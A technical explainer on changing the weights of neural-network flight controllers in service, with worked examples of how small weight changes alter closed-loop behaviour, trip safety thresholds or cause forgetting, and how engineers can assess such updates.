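# Changing the weights of a neural-network flight controller in service: effects on the whole system and how to assess them

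## Learned flight controllers and how their weights are changed

A flight controller is the part of a drone, aircraft or satellite that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors, control surfaces or reaction wheels (flywheels that turn a satellite), usually many times a second. In most vehicles, it is a formula with a few constants that an engineer tunes. Some newer vehicles instead use a learned controller, a neural network whose weights are set by training on recorded data or in simulation. The weights are the constants in the network's long chain of multiplications and additions.

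Operators sometimes want to change the weights after the vehicle has entered service. Any such change is an update, and the version now in service is the incumbent. Whoever has to approve an update can compare every new weight with the incumbent's and still learn almost nothing about how the vehicle will fly.

### From observation to command

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes control as a repeating process. The controller receives the drone's current state, such as its position relative to where it should be, and computes a command for an actuator. The actuator changes how the drone flies, and the new state becomes the next input. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, which consists of the vehicle, its actuators and the air or space around it. The controller and plant together form the closed loop. The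 control law, which machine-learning papers call the policy, is the mapping from what the controller observes to what it commands, whether a formula or a network computes it.

Where the plant begins depends on what the network commands. The network in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), built for quadrotors (four-rotor drones), sends a command to each of the four motors. The network flown in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sends a total thrust and three turn rates to a conventional inner controller, which drives the motors. For this network, the inner controller is part of the plant, so retuning it changes the closed loop even if the network's weights stay the same.

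Inside the network, the numbers pass through layers of neurons. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit that multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, sums the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons usually also add a constant, called the bias, to this sum. From here on, "weights" includes biases.

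An invented network is small enough to write out. Take a vehicle that turns about a single axis. It observes its angle error e in degrees and its turn rate ω in degrees per second, and it commands an angular acceleration u in degrees per second squared. Two neurons sit between observation and command:

h₁ = max(0, 2e + 3ω)

h₂ = max(0, −2e − 3ω)

u = −h₁ + h₂

The network has nine parameters, the six weights shown and three biases, which are all zero here. If the vehicle is at rest, 4° off target, then h₁ is 8, h₂ is 0, and the command is −8. A tenth of a second later, the error is 3.96° and the vehicle is turning back at 0.8°/s. With these values as the next observation, h₁ is 7.92 − 2.4 = 5.52, and the command weakens to −5.52 because the vehicle is already turning toward the target. The loop repeats until error and rate are both close to zero.

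Neural-network flight controllers differ mainly in size. Kessler and colleagues' network for a gliding drone has six inputs and hidden layers of six, four and one neurons, for a total of 77 parameters. Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor network has 2,084. The hovering network in *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) has two hidden layers of 512 neurons, so it has about 270,000.

Nobody picks these numbers one at a time. Kessler and colleagues trained theirs to copy a conventional controller that they had tuned by hand: they recorded 216 pairs of state and command from nine simulated flights and adjusted the network until it gave similar commands. In each training step the algorithm runs the examples through the network, measures the error L, works out how L depends on every weight w, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

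w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning, the other main method, needs no expert to copy. The designer writes a reward that scores how well a flight goes, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. In both methods, each step generally changes all the trainable weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from the incumbent controller's weights instead of random ones.

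### Gains and weights

The usual classical controller for pointing a vehicle is the proportional-derivative law:

u = −k_p · e − k_d · ω

Its two constants, the gains, have a physical meaning. The proportional gain k_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the vehicle towards its target, and the derivative gain k_d acts like a damper that resists the motion. An engineer can work out on paper how changing a gain will affect the motion. With k_p = 2 and k_d = 3, the invented vehicle has a natural frequency of √2, about 1.4 radians per second, and a damping ratio of 3/(2√2), about 1.06, so it returns without overshoot. Doubling k_p raises the frequency to 2 radians per second and lowers the damping ratio to 0.75, so the vehicle returns faster but overshoots by about 3 per cent. The research satellite InnoCube flew with a law of this kind, tuned by hand by its engineers, before Djebko,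 Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, tried a network on the satellite.

The small network above computes exactly this law, with gains of 2 and 3. One neuron handles the cases where 2e + 3ω is positive and the other those where it is negative. But the network has nine numbers where the formula has two, and moving one of the nine does not amount to moving a gain. Raise the first neuron's weight on e from 2 to 2.5 and leave everything else alone:

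| Error (°) | Turn rate (°/s) | Command before | Command after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| −4 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| 0 | +3 | −9 | −9 |
| +4 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| −4 | +3 | −1 | 0 |

The vehicle now corrects harder on one side than on the other. In the last two rows, where the vehicle is already swinging back towards the target, the mild braking command is gone. No setting of k_p and k_d produces this pattern, so the change cannot be described as a change in stiffness.

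A gain also acts in every situation, but always in the same known way. The effect of a weight depends on which neurons are active, which in turn depends on the observation. With two neurons, a reader can still trace the effects of a weight change by hand, but this soon becomes infeasible in a network with several layers, because a weight in the first layer affects every layer after it.

Classical controllers also take work to adjust. Eschmann and colleagues point out that a new propeller or battery type often means retuning a whole cascade of them. However, the person retuning them knows what each parameter does.

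### Why operators change the weights

Training in simulation is cheap and safe, but the simulation is often wrong. Pan and colleagues note that simulators tend to miss turbulence, sensor noise and actuator delays. Their starting network, trained on a deliberately crude model, hovered about 1.2 m from its target under a large disturbance.

A simulation that was accurate at first can also become inaccurate. Ren and colleagues list hardware wear, battery depletion and complex aerodynamic effects as discrepancies that a fixed network cannot compensate for, and damage can cause the same problem abruptly. The rules can also change while the vehicle stays the same. InnoCube's operators tightened the satellite's safety limits after launch, but the network had already been trained with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so its weights did not reflect the new limit. A new task can have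 the same effect. According to Eschmann and colleagues, developers of racing drones commonly train a network for one track and then have to retrain it fully for a different one.

A controller can adapt to some changes in the vehicle without new weights. Eschmann and colleagues gave their network a memory, a set of internal values that it carries from one time step to the next, and trained it to imitate 1,000 specialist networks, each for a different simulated quadrotor. In flight, the memory captures how the current vehicle responds while the weights stay fixed, so there is no update to approve. With the same 2,084 weights, the network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, and coped with mismatched propellers. On a simulated drone with more than twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of any in training, flight stayed stable but the height error was substantial. The approach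 can postpone the need for updates, perhaps for a long time, but does not remove it.

### Routes of change

Retraining on the ground gives the most opportunity for inspection. Engineers correct the simulator or the reward, train a candidate, and load the new file into the vehicle. InnoCube can hold several network files and switch between them on command from the ground. The developers, a separate test team and the approving authority can all examine the candidate while the current controller keeps flying. Training need not take long. Eschmann and colleagues trained their 1,000 specialists in about 34 hours on one laptop, and the final network in another 1.9 hours. Inspection can take days or months, depending on how much time the operator allows. Less time is available if the current controller has become unsafe, because the vehicle must then stay on the ground or fly at risk during inspection.

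In a narrower form of fine-tuning, the engineer freezes most of the weights and trains the rest, or freezes all of them and trains a small addition. Pan and colleagues tried the second option, using low-rank adaptation. The connections between two layers of 512 neurons have 262,144 weights, which form a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation keeps W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two smaller matrices, which are trained. If B is 512 × 4 and A is 4 × 512, for example, they hold 4,096 numbers in total. Under the large disturbance, the network hovered 0.105 m from the target with all its weights retrained and 0.125 m from it with the small addition.

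Pan and colleagues made this addition during flight, but the technique works equally well on the ground, where the same people have the same time to inspect the result. The one advantage is that deleting the addition restores the incumbent controller exactly. Changing few numbers does not mean that the behaviour has changed little, because the addition contributes to the layer's output in nearly every situation the vehicle meets.

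In on-board adaptation, an algorithm collects the latest flight data, corrects its model of the vehicle, trains the network against that model and loads the new weights into the running controller. In the system of Pan and colleagues this happens about every five seconds while the controller issues 50 commands a second, so each set of weights is used for roughly 250 commands. Only software can check the weights in that time. People can examine the learning algorithm before take-off and the logs after landing, but not each new set of weights before it is used. Ren and colleagues used a similar loop to raise a quadrotor's peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes an earlier programme, run from 1999 to 2009, in which NASA and Boeing tested learning networks on a modified F-15.

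The remaining route is direct editing, in which somebody changes the weights by hand or by rule, without training. An engineer might round the weights to fit a smaller processor, or rescale the last layer after fitting stronger motors. Some edits have predictable effects. Multiplying both output weights of the invented network by 0.8 cuts every command by a fifth, as if both gains had fallen by a fifth. Edits deeper in the network can't be interpreted this simply, as the table showed. The same people can inspect an edited network for as long as they would a retrained one. The danger is more that, because an edit takes only minutes, people may get used to treating it as a change of settings when it has produced a new control law.

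### Three levels of assessment

Inspectors can examine an update at three levels, and a good result at one does not carry over to the next.

At the level of network output, the check is to feed the incumbent and the update the same observations and compare their commands. A natural measure is the largest difference in command over a chosen set of observations, which is 2°/s² for the five in the table. This check is easy to run and needs no model of the vehicle. Kessler and colleagues describe a family of tools that also examine a network in isolation, but over ranges of inputs instead of single points.

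Closed-loop response is how the vehicle behaves when the network's commands move it and the movement changes the next observation. Settling time measures how long the error takes to come within a stated band and stay there. If the invented vehicle's commands are treated as changing continuously, its return from +4° to within 1° takes 2.0 seconds with the incumbent and 1.8 seconds with the altered weight. The return from −4° also drops from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds. Both versions give the same command, +8, when the vehicle is at rest at −4°, but on its way back it passes through states where the command has changed.

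According to *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (2023), much of the work on networks that imitate optimal spacecraft manoeuvres has suffered from training data that cover too little of the possible range of states. The vehicle drifts out of the region covered by the examples, and the closed loop becomes unstable. This can happen even when the network matches the examples closely.

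System-level behaviour is what the whole vehicle does over a flight: whether it stays stable and within its limits, finishes the mission and avoids disturbing its other subsystems. One measure is the number of times per flight that an independent safety monitor must intervene. For InnoCube's network, this was zero in every experiment that Djebko and colleagues report. This number can rise even as settling time improves. A satellite that reaches its target sooner by spinning faster may also strain its antennas and weaken its radio link, and a record of pointing error alone would show the faster arrival but not these effects.

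## Why a small weight change can have a large effect on the flight

Changing the weights alters the control law, which changes the vehicle's trajectory, which in turn changes how the whole vehicle behaves. Engineers can put an upper limit on the change in the control law and estimate the change in trajectory quite well near a known flight. No general formula covers the effect on the whole vehicle, because it depends on limits and neighbouring systems outside the network.

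### From weights to commands

The standard limit on how far a command can move uses the norms of the network's layers. The norm of a layer (strictly, its spectral norm) is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can lengthen an input vector. In the form that *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) quotes from earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues, the output of an n-layer network changes by at most

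2.72 · B · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖Uₙ‖/‖Wₙ‖)

U₁ to Uₙ are the changes to the layers, B is the length of the longest observation, and 2.72 is Euler's number, rounded. The limit holds for networks whose activation function replaces negative sums with zero, if no layer changes by more than 1/n of its norm.

The two-neuron network above has layer norms of 5.10 and 1.41, and raising one weight from 2 to 2.5 is a change with a norm of 0.5. An observation with an error of 4° and a turn rate of 3°/s has a length of 5. For observations up to that length, the limit on the change in output is 2.72 · 5 · 7.21 · 0.098 = 9.6°/s². The largest actual change is 2.5°/s², which occurs at an error of 5° and no turn rate.

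Tracing the change layer by layer gives a tighter limit. The altered neuron's output changes by at most 0.5 · 5 = 2.5, and the output layer multiplies this by at most 1.41, so the command changes by at most 3.5°/s². *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives limits for several altered layers in a similar way. If only one layer changes, the only layer norms in the limit are those of the layers after it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reviews this result.

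The gap between the limit and the true value widens as networks get deeper. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) explains that a layer's norm is rarely below 1, so the product of the norms grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three layers with a norm of 5 give a product of 125, and six give 15,625. To reach the limit, a real signal would have to arrive at every layer in the direction that the layer stretches most, which hardly ever happens. The limit also covers every observation of a given length, including ones that the vehicle will never meet. It doesn't help identify the weights that matter, either. Researchers often combine it with random weight changes of equal size in all directions, and *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that this treats every weight as equally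 sensitive.

A weight change cannot alter an image classifier's decision if the winning class leads by more than the change can move the output. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* conversely calculates the smallest weight change that could flip a decision. A flight controller has no such margin, because any change in command moves the vehicle slightly and so changes the next observation.

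### From commands to a trajectory

Let x be the vehicle's state, θ the weights, u = π(x, θ) the command, and dx/dt = f(x, u) the vehicle's motion. The matrix S holds the derivative of the state with respect to the weights. It has one column per weight, and each column gives the shift in the state at time t per unit change in that weight. Differentiating the motion with respect to θ gives the sensitivity equation:

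dS/dt = (f_x + f_u π_x) S + f_u π_θ

Subscripts mark partial derivatives, and S starts at zero because the weights do not affect where the flight begins. The last term is the immediate effect of the weight, which changes the current command (π_θ) and, through it, the motion (f_u). The term in brackets determines whether existing displacement grows or fades. It combines the vehicle's own tendency to drift (f_x) with the controller's correction (f_u π_x). If the correction is stronger, existing displacement fades and S stays small, but if the drift is stronger, that displacement grows while the weight change keeps adding more.

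A similar argument gives a limit that also holds for large weight changes. Suppose the two versions' commands never differ by more than ε, a unit of command changes dx/dt by at most b, and neighbouring trajectories of the incumbent's closed loop separate at a rate of at most L. Then the two flights differ after time t by at most

(bε/L) · (exp(Lt) − 1)

If the closed loop instead pulls neighbouring trajectories together at a rate c, the difference between them never exceeds bε/c. With bε = 0.01 per second and a rate of 0.5 per second, the limit after 20 seconds is about 440 if the trajectories can separate at that rate and 0.02 if they converge at it. So one can predict almost nothing about the flight from the largest command difference alone.

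### An update that shrinks the region of attraction

A single-neuron controller shows both cases in one loop. Time runs in steps, and x is the distance from the target:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, with u = −a · tanh(x/a)

Without control, the distance grows by a fifth at every step. The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and levels off at 1 when z is large. The neuron has an input weight of 1/a and an output weight of −a, so its command never exceeds a in size. The current controller has a = 1. An update sets a = 0.9, which changes the input weight from 1 to 1.11 and the output weight from −1 to −0.9.

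Near the target, tanh(x/a) is about x/a, so the command is about −x whatever the value of a, and both versions cut the distance to about a fifth at each step. Far from the target, the command levels off at its maximum size, a. The plant adds 0.2x per step, so the loop recovers only if 0.2x is less than a. That limits the starting distance to about 5.0 for the incumbent and 4.5 for the update. The set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target is called its region of attraction, and the update makes it a tenth smaller.

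The table shows the flights that start at 4.7, between the two edges. The last column is the forecast from the step-by-step sensitivity equation, Sₖ₊₁ = (1.2 + ∂u/∂x) Sₖ + ∂u/∂a, calculated along the incumbent's flight.

| Step | Incumbent (a = 1) | Update (a = 0.9) | Update, as forecast from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 7.58 | 5.42 |
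| 20 | 0.00 | 12.17 | 0.01 |

The outcomes differ only for starts between 4.5 and 5, where the incumbent settles and the update diverges, although their commands never differ by more than 0.1. Few ordinary checks would detect this. Both control laws have the same slope at the target, so any stability margin calculated there is also the same. Both versions come within 0.01 of the target in four steps from a start at 1, and both recover from a start at 4.

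The forecast is nearly exact for ten steps, then fails badly. At step 20, it puts the updated vehicle almost on target, because S describes flights very close to the incumbent's, and the incumbent returns to the target. The calculation doesn't account for the edge having moved past the starting point. The exponential limit, which for this loop is 0.1 · (1.2ᵏ − 1)/0.2, does show that a large difference is possible. The limit is 0.74 at step 5, almost equal to the true difference, and 18.7 at step 20, where the true difference is 12.2.

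### Sensitivities of spacecraft networks

Origer and Izzo (2024), in *Closing the gap*, solved the sensitivity equation for two simulated spacecraft, each steered by a neural network. One spacecraft makes a 4.6-year transfer from the asteroid belt to a circular orbit nearer the Sun, and the other makes a 38-minute descent to the asteroid Psyche. Both networks were trained to imitate several hundred thousand optimal trajectories, but small imitation errors remained and added up during the flight. On one transfer, the spacecraft missed its target by 1,241,662 km.

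To correct this, Origer and Izzo simulate the network flying from a known starting state for the time the optimal flight would take, and integrate S alongside the motion. The transfer network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 34,300 weights. The state consists of six numbers for position and velocity, so S has about 206,000 entries, each with its own differential equation. The loss is the square of the miss at the end of the flight. They use S to convert the loss's gradient with respect to the final state into a gradient with respect to the weights, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeat the process.

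After refinement on that single transfer, the network missed by 2,991 km instead. For a single landing, refinement reduced the position error from 452 m to 5.4 m and the velocity error from 0.9 to 0.5 m/s. Over batches of 500 trajectories, the average reduction for the transfer was smaller, at 70 per cent in both position and velocity. For the landing, it was 98 per cent in position and 40 per cent in velocity. The usual alternative, collecting more expert examples from the states that the network visits, reduced these errors by 14 to 28 per cent. Because S grows with the number of weights, Origer and Izzo recommend their method only for small networks.

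An assessor could also multiply S by the difference between the new and old weights to estimate the shift in arrival. For a single starting state, simulating both versions is simpler and more reliable, but one calculation of S covers every possible small update and shows which weights the arrival depends on most.

### Taylor expansions around a flight

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), at the European Space Agency, studied such networks under changes in the starting state rather than the weights. In *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, they trained 27 networks of different sizes to bring a simulated quadcopter to a hover. At the hover point, the bracketed term in the sensitivity equation, f_x + f_u π_x, is a fixed matrix. Its eigenvalues determine whether a small disturbance dies out, how fast, and with what oscillation. All 27 networks were stable at the hover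 point.

The eigenvalues describe the response only to small disturbances, as the example above showed. Izzo and colleagues therefore also expanded a whole flight, a sideways move of 4 m, as a Taylor polynomial in the starting state. The linear terms correspond to S, and the higher-order terms describe the nonlinear part of the response. With five state variables and terms up to seventh order, each polynomial has 791 terms. After 1.5 times the optimal flight time, all the coefficients were below 0.001, so according to the polynomial, every nearby start reached the hover point with that precision.

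"Nearby" meant within about 0.1 of the original starting state. Izzo and colleagues approximated this radius from the ratio of the last two orders of coefficients. The radius varied during the flight and fell sharply around the optimal arrival time of 2.06 s. For a start displaced by 0.1 in every variable, the polynomial followed the true flight well at most times but failed completely at about 2 s.

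The expansion gives the state at a chosen time, but mission requirements usually concern an event, such as reaching a certain height. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) solved for the time of the event and eliminated it from the polynomial. In their test, a spacecraft whose starting mass was uncertain by 5 per cent had to arrive 1 km above Psyche at no more than 15 m/s in at least 95 per cent of cases. Assuming normally distributed arrival velocities, they calculated from the polynomial that 98 per cent of cases would meet the speed limit. They also ran 10,000 random simulations for each state variable, and the networks always tolerated larger disturbances than the radius estimated from the polynomial. This is reassuring, but each radius covers disturbances in only one variable at a time.

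An expansion of this kind describes one fixed set of weights, so every update needs a new expansion. In principle, the polynomial could include the weights as parameters, alongside the starting state. But even for the small networks of Origer and colleagues, with about 2,500 weights each, there would be over three million second-order terms in the weights alone for each state variable.

### Where performance depends roughly on the weights

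So far, the state at any fixed time has depended smoothly, if sometimes steeply, on the weights. A score for a whole flight may not depend on them smoothly. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) explains this with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which trajectories that start almost together move apart. For the scalar loop at the edge of its region of attraction, λ is ln 1.2, or about 0.18 per step.

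Scores in reinforcement learning usually count later steps for less, by a discount factor γ per step. If trajectories separate faster than the discount shrinks their differences (λ > −log γ), the score may have no derivative with respect to the weights. Wang and colleagues can still guarantee that the score changes at most in proportion to the weight change raised to the power −log γ/λ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.18, the power is 0.055, so halving the guaranteed limit on the change in score would require a weight change about 290,000 times smaller.

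Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained networks to copy an expert that controls a simulated two-legged walker, with plentiful data and no random disturbances. The copying error fell smoothly, but the walker's score over 1,000 steps varied widely, even between one training step and the next. They then took a network that walked well, moved its weights by small amounts along two training directions, and ran each variant 20 times. Neighbouring variants walked well or badly with no visible pattern, although their copying errors hardly differed. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not eliminate this variation, but using a running average of the weights over recent training steps greatly reduced it.

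Block and colleagues also built a simple loop in which the loss from a copying deviation of size δ grows exponentially with δ times the number of steps, while the copying error stays of order δ². Someone judging an update can therefore infer little about a long flight from a low training loss.

Unlike a vehicle in free flight, a walker makes and breaks contact with the ground, and a slight loss of balance makes it fall. A colleague of Block's repeated the test on a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter and found the effect benign. But contact is not the only cause. *PIPPS* (2019) reports chaos-like sensitivity in a cart balancing a pole when the controller's parameters were shifted along one random direction, with the random numbers kept fixed to rule out chance.

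The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) discusses earlier experiments that moved networks' weights along the direction that training would choose. Small steps raised the score, but slightly larger ones made it drop sharply. The paper's explanation is that the loss tends to curve strongly along the training direction, more so than along random ones. Fine-tuning moves the weights in such directions, so tests in which the current controller withstood random weight changes are weak evidence that it will withstand a fine-tuning step of the same size.

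### From a trajectory to the whole vehicle

A vehicle has many thresholds, and a smooth change in its trajectory can push it across one. In the two-neuron network, for example, a vehicle released at rest from a positive error reaches a peak turn rate, per second, of 0.5 times that error with the incumbent weights and 0.58 times with the altered weight. Suppose a monitor puts the vehicle into safe mode (a fallback state in which it suspends its mission) when the turn rate exceeds 5°/s. The incumbent triggers safe mode only from errors above 10°, but the altered version does so from 8.6°. A start at 9°, which used to produce a normal turn, now ends the mission for the day. A comparison of settling times would have favoured the update because it settles faster.

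Actuator limits work in the same way. A reaction wheel at its top speed gives no more torque in that direction, whatever the network commands. An update that needs 2 per cent more wheel speed than the current weights will go unnoticed if the wheel has 10 per cent in reserve, but if it has only 1 per cent, the vehicle will stop responding in the middle of a turn.

Some control laws contain a switch. The landing network of Origer and Izzo, for example, had to learn a throttle that jumps between zero and full. At the starting values in their problem, an 80 N engine accelerates a 600 kg spacecraft at 0.13 m/s². If changed weights delay the switch by one second, the velocity is off by 0.13 m/s, and five minutes later the spacecraft is 40 m from where it should be.

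Other effects arise because the controller's commands also move other systems on the vehicle. A solar panel or antenna boom bends at its own natural frequency. If the commands oscillate at half that frequency, the panel moves only about a third more than it would under a steady push of the same strength. At the natural frequency, a panel with 0.5 per cent damping moves a hundred times as much as it would under the steady push. A weight update that makes the controller respond faster can shift its commands towards that frequency, and training will not reveal the problem if the training model treats the vehicle as rigid.

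Pointing and power budgets also create thresholds. A camera that tolerates 0.10° of pointing error during an exposure takes sharp pictures at 0.09° and blurred ones at 0.11°. If the radio, the payload and the wheels together draw 57 W of an available 60 W, an update that adds 4 W to the wheels' peak can make the power system switch something off.

Engineers also tune other controllers and filters to work with the current network. A navigation loop may rely on the vehicle reaching a commanded attitude within two seconds, or a filter may smooth the sensor data but add a small delay. Izzo and colleagues calculated how much delay each of their networks could tolerate before hovering became unstable. Two networks copied the optimal commands almost equally well, with average errors of 0.0060 and 0.0064, but tolerated delays of 24 and 91 milliseconds respectively. A filter that adds 40 milliseconds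 would therefore make hovering unstable for the network with the smaller error but not for the other. These two networks also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing weights. It does show that the copying error does not predict the delay margin, so engineers have to recalculate the margin for each update.

### When the effect is predictable

The sensitivity forecast is accurate if the weight change is small enough. Engineers can check this with little computation by simulating controllers part of the way between the incumbent and the update. If half the weight change produces about half the effect, the forecast is probably sound. The scalar example fails this check. With half the change, at a = 0.95, the edge lies at 4.75 and a start at 4.7 still ends on target, but with the full change the same start diverges.

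Strong stability can keep the two flights close even when the weight change is not small. Within 1 unit of the target, the incumbent in the example reduces the distance between neighbouring trajectories at each step to at most 0.78 of its previous value, and the two versions' commands differ by at most 0.038. The flights therefore stay within 0.038/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.17, of each other, however long they last. The practical difficulty is showing that the vehicle stays in that region.

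A short flight also limits the effect of a weight change. Over three steps, the exponential limit for the scalar example is 0.36, even in the unstable region. Wang and colleagues note that a score over a finite flight is smooth in the weights if the vehicle's motion is differentiable, which excludes landings, collisions and hard switches. But a smooth function can still be steep. At step 14 of the flight from 4.7, changing *a* by 0.01 shifts the incumbent's position by about 0.5.

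Design choices also affect how much weight change the network in service tolerates. A conventional inner controller, like the one beneath the quadrotor network of Ren and colleagues, should make the flight less sensitive to the weights because it corrects small disturbances before the network has to respond. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) tested this idea on simulated characters and found a smaller benefit for trained networks than for movements planned directly.

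The training method seems to matter more. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested 64 randomly altered copies of each trained network and measured how large the alterations could get before half the copies failed the task. Networks trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by scoring many varied copies of it, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much alteration as networks trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method. The ratio depended on the definition of failure. The tasks were simple simulations and the alterations were random, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning.

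## Retraining on the ground: how intended behaviour is lost and how to limit it

Retraining changes the weights to raise the training score. Behaviour that doesn't affect this score can change without showing up in the training record. This happens when the new data leave out a situation, when a changed reward favours something its designers did not intend, or when all the data come from flights with the controller already in service.

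### Situations missing from the new data

Retraining data may constrain the weights very little, as the single-neuron controller u = −a · tanh(x/a) shows. Suppose engineers retrain it on flights that stayed within 0.3 of the target. In that range, the commands for a = 1 and a = 0.9 differ by at most 0.002, so even a slight preference for smaller commands can move a to 0.9. The vehicle then no longer returns from 4.7, as the earlier table showed.

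In larger networks, each training step changes weights that serve many situations at once, and much more of the intended behaviour can be lost. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated parking controllers on four tasks in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking space: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply once training moved on to the 25° spaces. By the end of the sequence, success on the earlier tasks was on average 90 percentage points lower than just after training on each. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks at random instead, the networks learned all four about as well as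 separately trained networks did, so they were large enough for all four tasks.

Forgetting can also happen within a single task. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm four jobs to complete in one attempt: hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object around a wall. The starting network could already do the last two jobs, but during fine-tuning the arm could not reach them until it had learned the first two, and by then the network had forgotten the last two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the last job was zero. Plain fine-tuning was no better in the end than training from scratch, and larger networks forgot as well.

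When engineers retrain a drone to correct drift on approach, its previously good landings can deteriorate while the training score rises. This can happen if most of the early training flights end before touchdown. Engineers will notice the deterioration only if they rerun the old landing cases.

### Rewards with side effects

A reward can have a side effect even when training works perfectly. Suppose the vehicle that turns about a single axis has a reward per second of −(e² + 0.25u²), which penalises angle error (e) and effort (u). A proportional-derivative law with k_p = 2 and k_d = 2 maximises this reward. To get faster turns, the designers reduce the effort penalty from 0.25 to 0.0625. The best gains are then k_p = 4 and k_d = 2.83, and the time to reduce the error to a tenth of its initial value falls from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

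The peak turn rate, which does not appear in the reward, rises from 0.64 to 0.91°/s per degree of initial error. As a result, a monitor that triggers safe mode at 5°/s now does so for initial errors above 5.5°, down from 7.8°. Adding a penalty on turn rate, −ω², to the reward brings the peak back to 0.64, but the error then takes 2.5 seconds to fall to a tenth of its initial value, longer than with the original weights. The faster correction depended on faster turning, so the designers have to decide how high a turn rate to accept for it. InnoCube's developers also trained its network with no limit on turn rate.

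Retraining can also remove a skill that brings no immediate reward. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a network that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which one branch contains a box-pushing puzzle. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward but gives the player equipment that matters much later. Plain fine-tuning favoured strategies that were rewarded sooner, and the network lost the ability to solve the puzzle. Similarly, a flight controller may stop conserving fuel and limiting actuator wear if its reward covers only the next few seconds.

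A reward that suits one task may not suit a similar one. Nolle and colleagues designed their reward for perpendicular parking and used it for all four tasks. With PPO, the success rate for parallel parking stayed at about 60 per cent even after longer training. Changing the training settings did not fix this, so they had to change the reward.

To spot side effects, engineers have to record quantities outside the reward, such as peak turn rate or energy used, for both the current controller and the retrained candidate. The reward is a poor measure of side effects because the candidate will usually score better on it.

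### Flight data recorded under the incumbent

The incumbent controller chose every command in the real flight data, so a model fitted to those data can misjudge the effect of other commands. In the scalar loop, the plant is xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ and the incumbent commands u = −x near the target, so the recordings there contain only steps in which x shrinks to 0.2x. The model xₖ₊₁ = 0.3xₖ + 0.1uₖ fits these recordings equally well, although it gives the commands only a tenth of their real effect. A controller trained on that model would learn u = −3x, which reaches the target in one step in the model. On the real vehicle, this command gives xₖ₊₁ = −1.8xₖ, so the vehicle swings further from the target at each step.

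A small test signal can distinguish the two models. If engineers add 0.1 to one command, the real vehicle moves an extra 0.1, but the wrong model predicts an extra 0.01. Test signals disturb the flight, so operators want to keep them small, but the effect of a smaller signal takes longer to separate from noise.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, separates three errors that arise when a network trained on recorded data enters a control loop:

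- The closed-loop identification error is already present in the training data. The active controller reacts to gusts and other disturbances, so its commands correlate with them, and the network learns part of the disturbance as if it were the vehicle's response.
- The action error appears at deployment. The network's commands take the vehicle to states that differ from those in the training data, where its weights may no longer be suitable.
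- The tracking error concerns weights that keep changing in flight. It is the gap between the current weights and the best ones, which themselves shift as the vehicle's state changes.

For a fixed update, the first two matter. Lippi tested them on a simulated joint whose stiffness has a cubic term, 0.15x³. A conventional controller kept the joint moving within about 0.3 radians while Lippi recorded 150 samples. The cubic term is only about 0.004 at 0.3 radians, well below the noise of 0.025, so the network could hardly learn it, but it would be 0.5 at 1.5 radians. Lippi then froze the network, added its output to the conventional controller's command, and gave the joint a much larger movement to follow. The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

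The other 36 runs had an average squared tracking error of 0.12, against 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, so anyone who averaged only the completed runs would have recommended the update. In a separate test, Lippi used a method that removes the identification error, but correcting this bias in the data left the action error in place: the frozen network still distorted the amplitude of the movement by 48 per cent.

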